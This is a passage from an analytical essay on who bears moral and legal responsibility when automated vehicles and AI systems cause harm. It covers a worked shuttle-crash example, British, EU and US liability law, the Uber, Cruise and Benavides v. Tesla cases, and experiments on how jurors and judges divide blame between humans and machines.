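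Ryan and colleagues accept that nobody can document every decision that might affect safety. Two examples worked by the method's own developers are also not enough to show that such diagrams prevent accidents. The evidence for a related method has similar limits. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) uses a table to trace each responsibility gap to a requirement for human oversight. In a user study, experts gave the resulting requirements higher average ratings than those from a standard method on six of seven quality measures. But most of the participants were students, and the researchers have not tried the method in industrial projects.

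### A shuttle that stops 15 centimetres too late

Suppose a hedge on the shuttle's route hides people until they are 12 metres ahead, so the shuttle must be able to stop within that distance. It travels at 8 metres per second, takes 0.7 seconds to respond and slows at 6 metres per second squared, so it stops in 10.9 metres. The safety engineer allows each part some leeway and checks each new limit with the other two values unchanged.

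| Change during the year | Limit | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| A more accurate but slower detector | Response within 0.75 seconds | 11.3 m |
| New brake pads | Slowing at 5.6 m/s² or more | 11.3 m |
| A faster timetable | Speed up to 8.2 m/s | 11.3 m |
| All three together | | 12.15 m |

Each change is as large as its limit allows. With any two of them, the shuttle could still stop within 11.8 metres, but with all three it needs 12.15. A man steps out from behind the hedge, 12 metres ahead. The shuttle hits him at about 1.3 metres per second, and he falls and breaks his hip.

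All three changes were causes, because the shuttle would have stopped in time if any one of them had not been made. But the detector team, the brake supplier and the operations manager all kept to the limits they were given. If the company had asked, each would have owed it an accurate report of their own change, but not a calculation that depended on the other two.

The safety engineer should have checked the three limits together, which takes one line of arithmetic. If she had the time and information to do it, she deserves some of the blame. If the company had assigned her only the separate limits to check and assigned nobody the total, the managers who divided the work owed the man a better division. This was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because someone could easily have known the total.

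A supervisor on board would have had very little responsibility for the outcome. The shuttle would have needed only about 2.2 seconds to stop after the man appeared, less than the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds in the simulator studies. She would still have been the obvious person to blame, because she would have been the only one there with a brake pedal.

Now suppose that the engineer did check the total and kept a metre in reserve. The company also tested the detector on 30,000 approaches to many kinds of people without a failure. The man is carrying a large mirror that reflects the empty road, so the detector takes an extra second to find him and the shuttle hits him. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, in which case there is a real gap in culpability. The company still chose to run a shuttle that it knew would fail occasionally, so it owes him an explanation and has a strong moral reason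 to pay for his treatment. It also owes other pedestrians a search for similar failures. It now knows about mirrors, so it can't plead ignorance if another of its shuttles hits someone carrying one.

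## How law, courts and the public assign blame

The shuttle company may have a moral duty to pay for the treatment of the man with the mirror, but his legal claim depends on where the shuttle runs. In Britain, under rules due to take full effect in 2027, an insurer would pay him without proof that anyone made a mistake. In the European Union, he could claim from the manufacturer if the shuttle was defective. In the United States, he would usually have to prove negligence or a defect, and a jury might divide the fault among several parties, including him.

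### Britain: a named company answers for the driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates legal roles that resemble an engineering allocation of safety requirements. Before a vehicle counts as self-driving, the government must authorise it and a company must act as its authorised self-driving entity. This company, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The vehicle is expected to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

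Some authorised vehicles will need a user-in-charge, a person on board who can take over. While the system is driving, she cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives, but she must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If a vehicle travels without a user-in-charge, a company licensed as an operator must oversee the trip and respond to problems.

The immunity ends if the system asks the user-in-charge to take over and the time allowed runs out. A manufacturer could abuse this rule by designing the system to hand over control just before a crash. The Act therefore requires that the request be noticeable, that the user have enough time to prepare, and that the vehicle deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. These requirements resemble Porter and colleagues' test that a role must be achievable, although regulators still have to decide how many seconds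 are enough.

Under a separate act from 2018, the vehicle's insurer compensates people injured while the vehicle was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Companies that break the rules can be fined or lose their authorisation. They also commit a crime if they give regulators false safety information or withhold safety information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured. In June 2025, the government set a target of spring 2026 for the first pilots of driverless taxi and bus services and the second half of 2027 for the full system.

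### European rules on defects, oversight and approval

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent, and it expressly counts software as a product. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while earlier products generally stay under the old rules. National traffic laws still apply, and in some countries they already make a vehicle's keeper or insurer pay.

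An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, which is difficult with a neural network. The directive therefore lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. Courts can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

An operator's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes an injured pedestrian. Suppose a defective detector and an inattentive supervisor together cause €100,000 of harm. The pedestrian can collect the whole sum from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover part of it from the supervisor or her employer. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its software updates introduce, which would matter for a change like the August 2025 release that led to Waymo's school-bus recall.

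Manufacturers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may limit it. The defence would probably fail in the mirror case, because engineers have long known that reflections cause sensor errors. A manufacturer might therefore have to pay compensation even if nobody deserved moral blame.

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, including by understanding its limits, resisting automation bias and being able to stop it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. These duties fall on the organisations, so a hospital can't meet its duties merely by naming a nurse as overseer.

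Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, because the Act leaves those to vehicle and aviation law, which must take the Act's requirements into account. The duties apply more directly to products such as medical devices that use AI, originally from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving that date to August 2028. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the Act sets no civil liability rules for automated driving, although a breach of the Act can serve as evidence of fault. A proposed directive on AI liability would have complemented the Act, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

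The United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 cover the approval and monitoring of vehicles and leave compensation to national law. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic also leaves compensation to national law. Since 2022, an automated system that complies with national rules has been able to meet the convention's requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver, but the convention doesn't make the system's maker liable.

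### The United States: who gets the ticket

The United States has no federal rule for dividing fault after an automated-driving crash, and injured people sue under state product liability law. As of May 2026, the main House bill on automated vehicles, the SELF DRIVE Act, was still in committee, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A competing Senate bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, focuses more on operational limits.

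States also regulate traffic offences. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to send a notice of noncompliance directly to the manufacturer or operating company, according to Mondaq. Unlike an ordinary ticket, the notice carries no fine, but it gives the state's motor vehicle department a record to use when deciding whether to restrict the company's permit. Texas instead treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator when enforcing traffic law.

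Both approaches make the company answerable even when a remote assistant gives bad advice, as in the January 2026 school-bus incident. This fits how the system is designed, since the company chose the assistant, the question and the rule for acting on the answer. It also means the company can't improve its driving record by asking assistants to make more decisions.

### The Uber prosecution

After the fatal Tempe crash in 2018, criminal liability fell on the operator, whom Uber had made responsible on paper for handling emergencies. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

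*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the charge because the automated system had also failed to identify the victim, and treats the operator as a moral crumple zone. The criticism is fair about the system as a whole, but it doesn't show that the operator was innocent. Prosecutors had video of one person breaking Uber's rule against using a phone. To convict the company, they would have had to connect a crime to decisions many people made over several years about braking delays, staffing and supervision.

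US prosecutors have found it easier to build a case against a driverless-car company on what it told regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report about its San Francisco crash. The report left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The British offence of giving false safety information takes the same approach. Such laws encourage honest reporting, but a company can report accurately on an allocation of safety requirements that was bad from the start.

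### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its level 2 Autopilot system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). They had been standing beside a parked SUV. FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking faces growing product liability risks* notes that neither McGee nor the software braked for the stop sign and flashing red light.

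Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. But in August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 percent of the responsibility to Tesla and 67 percent to McGee. The jurors thought Tesla had put too few safeguards on Autopilot against misuse by drivers, according to Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025).

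Tesla owed $19.5 million in compensatory damages to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of the damages, so if this $42.6 million is a third of the whole, the jury valued the harm at about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the total it owed to about $243 million.

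In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending. On 9 July, the Chamber and other industry groups filed a brief arguing that the verdict would create a duty to fit cars with safety features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that on the same day, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the verdict, order a new trial or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages.

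The effect of such a cap depends on which compensatory damages count. A cap of three times Tesla's own share would be about $128 million and would reduce its total bill to about $170 million. A cap of three times the whole $129 million would be $387 million, well above the punitive award, so it would not reduce the bill.

The driver had a duty to supervise the level 2 car, but the jury held Tesla partly responsible for whether he would do so. This agrees with the evidence that people supervise reliable automation badly. Tesla's best counter-argument is about causation, since a driver who presses the accelerator while looking at the floor could crash any car. The plaintiffs' case therefore depends on the claim that Autopilot, or the lack of stronger safeguards, made this driver more likely to look away.

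### Blame when both the human and the machine err

Awad and Levine (2020) ran five experiments on how people assign blame when two drivers share control of a car. Participants read about a primary driver and a secondary driver who could intervene. Either one could be a human or a machine, and the car always killed at least one pedestrian. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was from 0 to 100. In most of the experiments, they also rated how far each driver had caused the death, and Awad and Levine combined the two ratings.

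When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame. In the first study, a machine that wrongly took over from a human and steered into a pedestrian got a blame score of 84, and the human got 19. When the primary driver failed to avoid a pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene, the human got more blame than the machine in all five studies.

| Study | Participants in the analysis | Scenario | Extra blame for the human, in points |
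|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

The fifth study is the best guide to the US public. The gap it found is between about 1 and 4 points, allowing for its margin of error. The fourth study used the same kind of material, so its larger gap probably reflects who took part. Awad and Levine warn that juries could be biased towards absolving manufacturers when both drivers err. A gap of 2.6 points is weak support for that warning, particularly as jurors hear evidence from both sides and discuss it before they decide.

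The second study found a larger effect that matters more to designers. The car and its maker scored 75.6 when a fully automated car failed to avoid the pedestrian, but 59.5 when a human supervising the car also failed, although the car had made the same mistake.

Other studies disagree about who gets blamed when a person and a machine share control. Young (2022), in *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?*, describes an online study where drivers got most of the blame for crashes that the researchers argue they couldn't reasonably have avoided. But the Society for Risk Analysis's *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports a study where people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer. These results suggest that people have no fixed tendency to blame the human or the machine, and that the details of each story affect whom they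 blame.

How much control the human has can affect how people assign responsibility. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, an experiment on legal decisions, participants read about a human working with an AI system that had a low, moderate or high level of involvement. Between the low and high levels, the responsibility they assigned to the human fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, and the responsibility they assigned to the AI rose from 1.99 to 4.76.

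### Blame when nobody is driving

When a fully automated car crashes, people mostly blame the company. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* asked 396 participants to rate how much they blamed each of five parties, and they gave little blame to the car's user and a lot to its manufacturer and the government. However, Zhai's *Not in Control, but Liable?* found that people still hold users partly responsible because they expect users to foresee the risks of using a driverless car.

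Ratings of this kind can exaggerate how much people blame a bystander. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the five-study paper, reports a score of 33 for the passenger of a fully automated car that failed to swerve. An ordinary car and its maker scored 36 when a human driver made the same mistake alone. A score in the thirties may therefore only mean that participants were reluctant to choose zero.

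Professional judges also seem to be harder on machines when there is no human driver to share the blame. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave 967 judges, nearly all of them trial judges, one of two cases about a taxi that hit a pedestrian. Glare from a mirrored building had misled the taxi's sensors in one case and its human driver in the other. All the judges read that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates.

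In the first case, the pedestrian crossed illegally while glancing at her phone. Judges assigned the taxi an average of 52 percent of the fault when it was driverless and 43 percent when a human was driving. Under the rules they applied, she could not recover damages if she was more than half at fault. With the driverless taxi, 67 percent of judges would have let her recover something, compared with 51 percent with the human driver.

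In the second case, the judges decided only how much to award for pain and suffering. The average award was $330,000 against the driverless taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one, but the median was $100,000 for both. A few very large awards raised the averages, and more judges awarded nothing when a human had been driving. The evidence of bias is therefore clearer for fault than for damages. Even for fault, the effect was modest. The human driver was named Brad for some judges and Bonnie for others, and they assigned Brad 39 percent of the fault on average and Bonnie 47 percent. That difference could have been due to chance.

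Cho and colleagues registered a larger Korean experiment, *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (2025), with 6,200 mock judges. It varies whether the driverless car had equipment, such as a new infrared camera, that could have prevented the crash. This is closer to a real product liability case, where the parties usually argue about what else the manufacturer could have installed.

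### What happens to the machine's share

Courts can't collect damages from software, so someone else has to bear any fault jurors would assign to it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reallocate that fault. They asked 199 mock jurors to divide responsibility for harm involving generative AI, such as a business losing its data, among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system itself. The jurors then learned that the system could not legally be at fault and divided responsibility again.

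In the first round, 36 percent of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. Three of them initially divided the fault for a leaked manuscript in the same way, with 15 percent going to the AI, but then reassigned that 15 percent differently.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
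| Another juror | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| The third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

If the victim lost $100,000 and each party paid only its own share, the company would owe $55,000 under the first juror's division and $30,000 under the third's. The victim could recover at most $90,000 under the first division and $75,000 under the third.

Of the 97 answers that blamed the AI, 73 percent moved some of the AI's fault to the victim or user instead of giving it all to the company. That figure includes jurors who scaled up everyone's share in proportion, like the second juror above. A stricter measure that excludes proportional scaling gives 27 percent. The cases didn't involve vehicles and the jurors didn't deliberate, so the percentages may not apply to a shuttle crash.

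The law could prevent this by adding the machine's share of fault to the company's, as it does with an employee's share. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19 percent of the fault to an employee and 45 percent to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64 percent put the employer past the 60 percent threshold at which a claimant could recover full damages from it.

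### How well the forecasts match the verdict

Marchant (2020) predicted that jurors would be particularly harsh on autonomous vehicles and award larger punitive damages more often. Awad and Levine feared that jurors would be too lenient on them when the human had also made a mistake. The Benavides verdict partly supports both views. The jury assigned McGee twice as much fault as Tesla, but its punitive award against Tesla exceeded the total compensatory damages.

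The two decisions can be consistent. Jurors divide fault by how much each party contributed to the crash, but they award punitive damages to punish a company and deter it from repeating its conduct. A driver who looks at the floor for a few seconds can contribute more to one death than the company does, even though the company creates the larger continuing risk by selling the same design to many people. This is only one verdict, and it is still under appeal, so it can't show how juries usually behave.

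### Whether it pays to hand a task to a person

Each rule gives designers a different reason to put a human in the loop.

| Rule | Who pays or gets the notice | Effect of a mistake by a supervising human |
|---|---|---|
| Florida fault shares | Each party, for its own share | Reduces the manufacturer's compensatory damages |
| EU product liability | Manufacturer of a defective product | None on what a third party can collect from it |
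| British insurance rule for self-driving vehicles | Insurer first | Insurer may recover some of the money from her |
| California notices | Manufacturer or operating company | None |

Suppose a car that can drive itself causes $10 million of harm in a crash, and the Florida rule applies. If nobody else was at fault, the manufacturer pays all of it. If the manufacturer requires the owner to supervise and a jury divides the fault as in Benavides, the manufacturer pays $3.3 million. Requiring supervision saves the manufacturer $6.7 million per crash even if owners never prevent one, so it has a reason to require supervision that it knows will fail.

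Punitive damages can cancel that saving. Tesla's total bill in Benavides is nearly twice the $129 million it would have owed in compensation had it been solely at fault. Even after the cut to about $170 million, it would pay more than that. But punitive awards are rare and unpredictable, so they deter less reliably than a rule that makes the manufacturer pay the victim in full.

The incentive is weaker when the supervisor is an employee, because employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence at work. If a jury divided the fault for a robotaxi crash between the company and its safety driver, the company would usually pay both shares. Criminal liability doesn't transfer this way, as the Uber operator's conviction shows. The British immunity protects a user-in-charge from part of this risk, but only in vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. A manufacturer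 can stay outside the authorisation system by selling its car as driver assistance, and the person behind the wheel then remains legally the driver.

A company might also give supervisors software that recommends or restricts their actions, in order to help them. *Don't blame me* (2026) studied 274 people who monitored a simulated drone through ten critical situations while a support system limited their choice of actions. It recommends interfaces that keep supervisors from treating the AI as a moral agent and that preserve their knowledge of the situation and their ability to change the outcome. If the software blocks the one action that would prevent a crash, the supervisor has lost the control that would justify blaming her, even though she may have signed the log.
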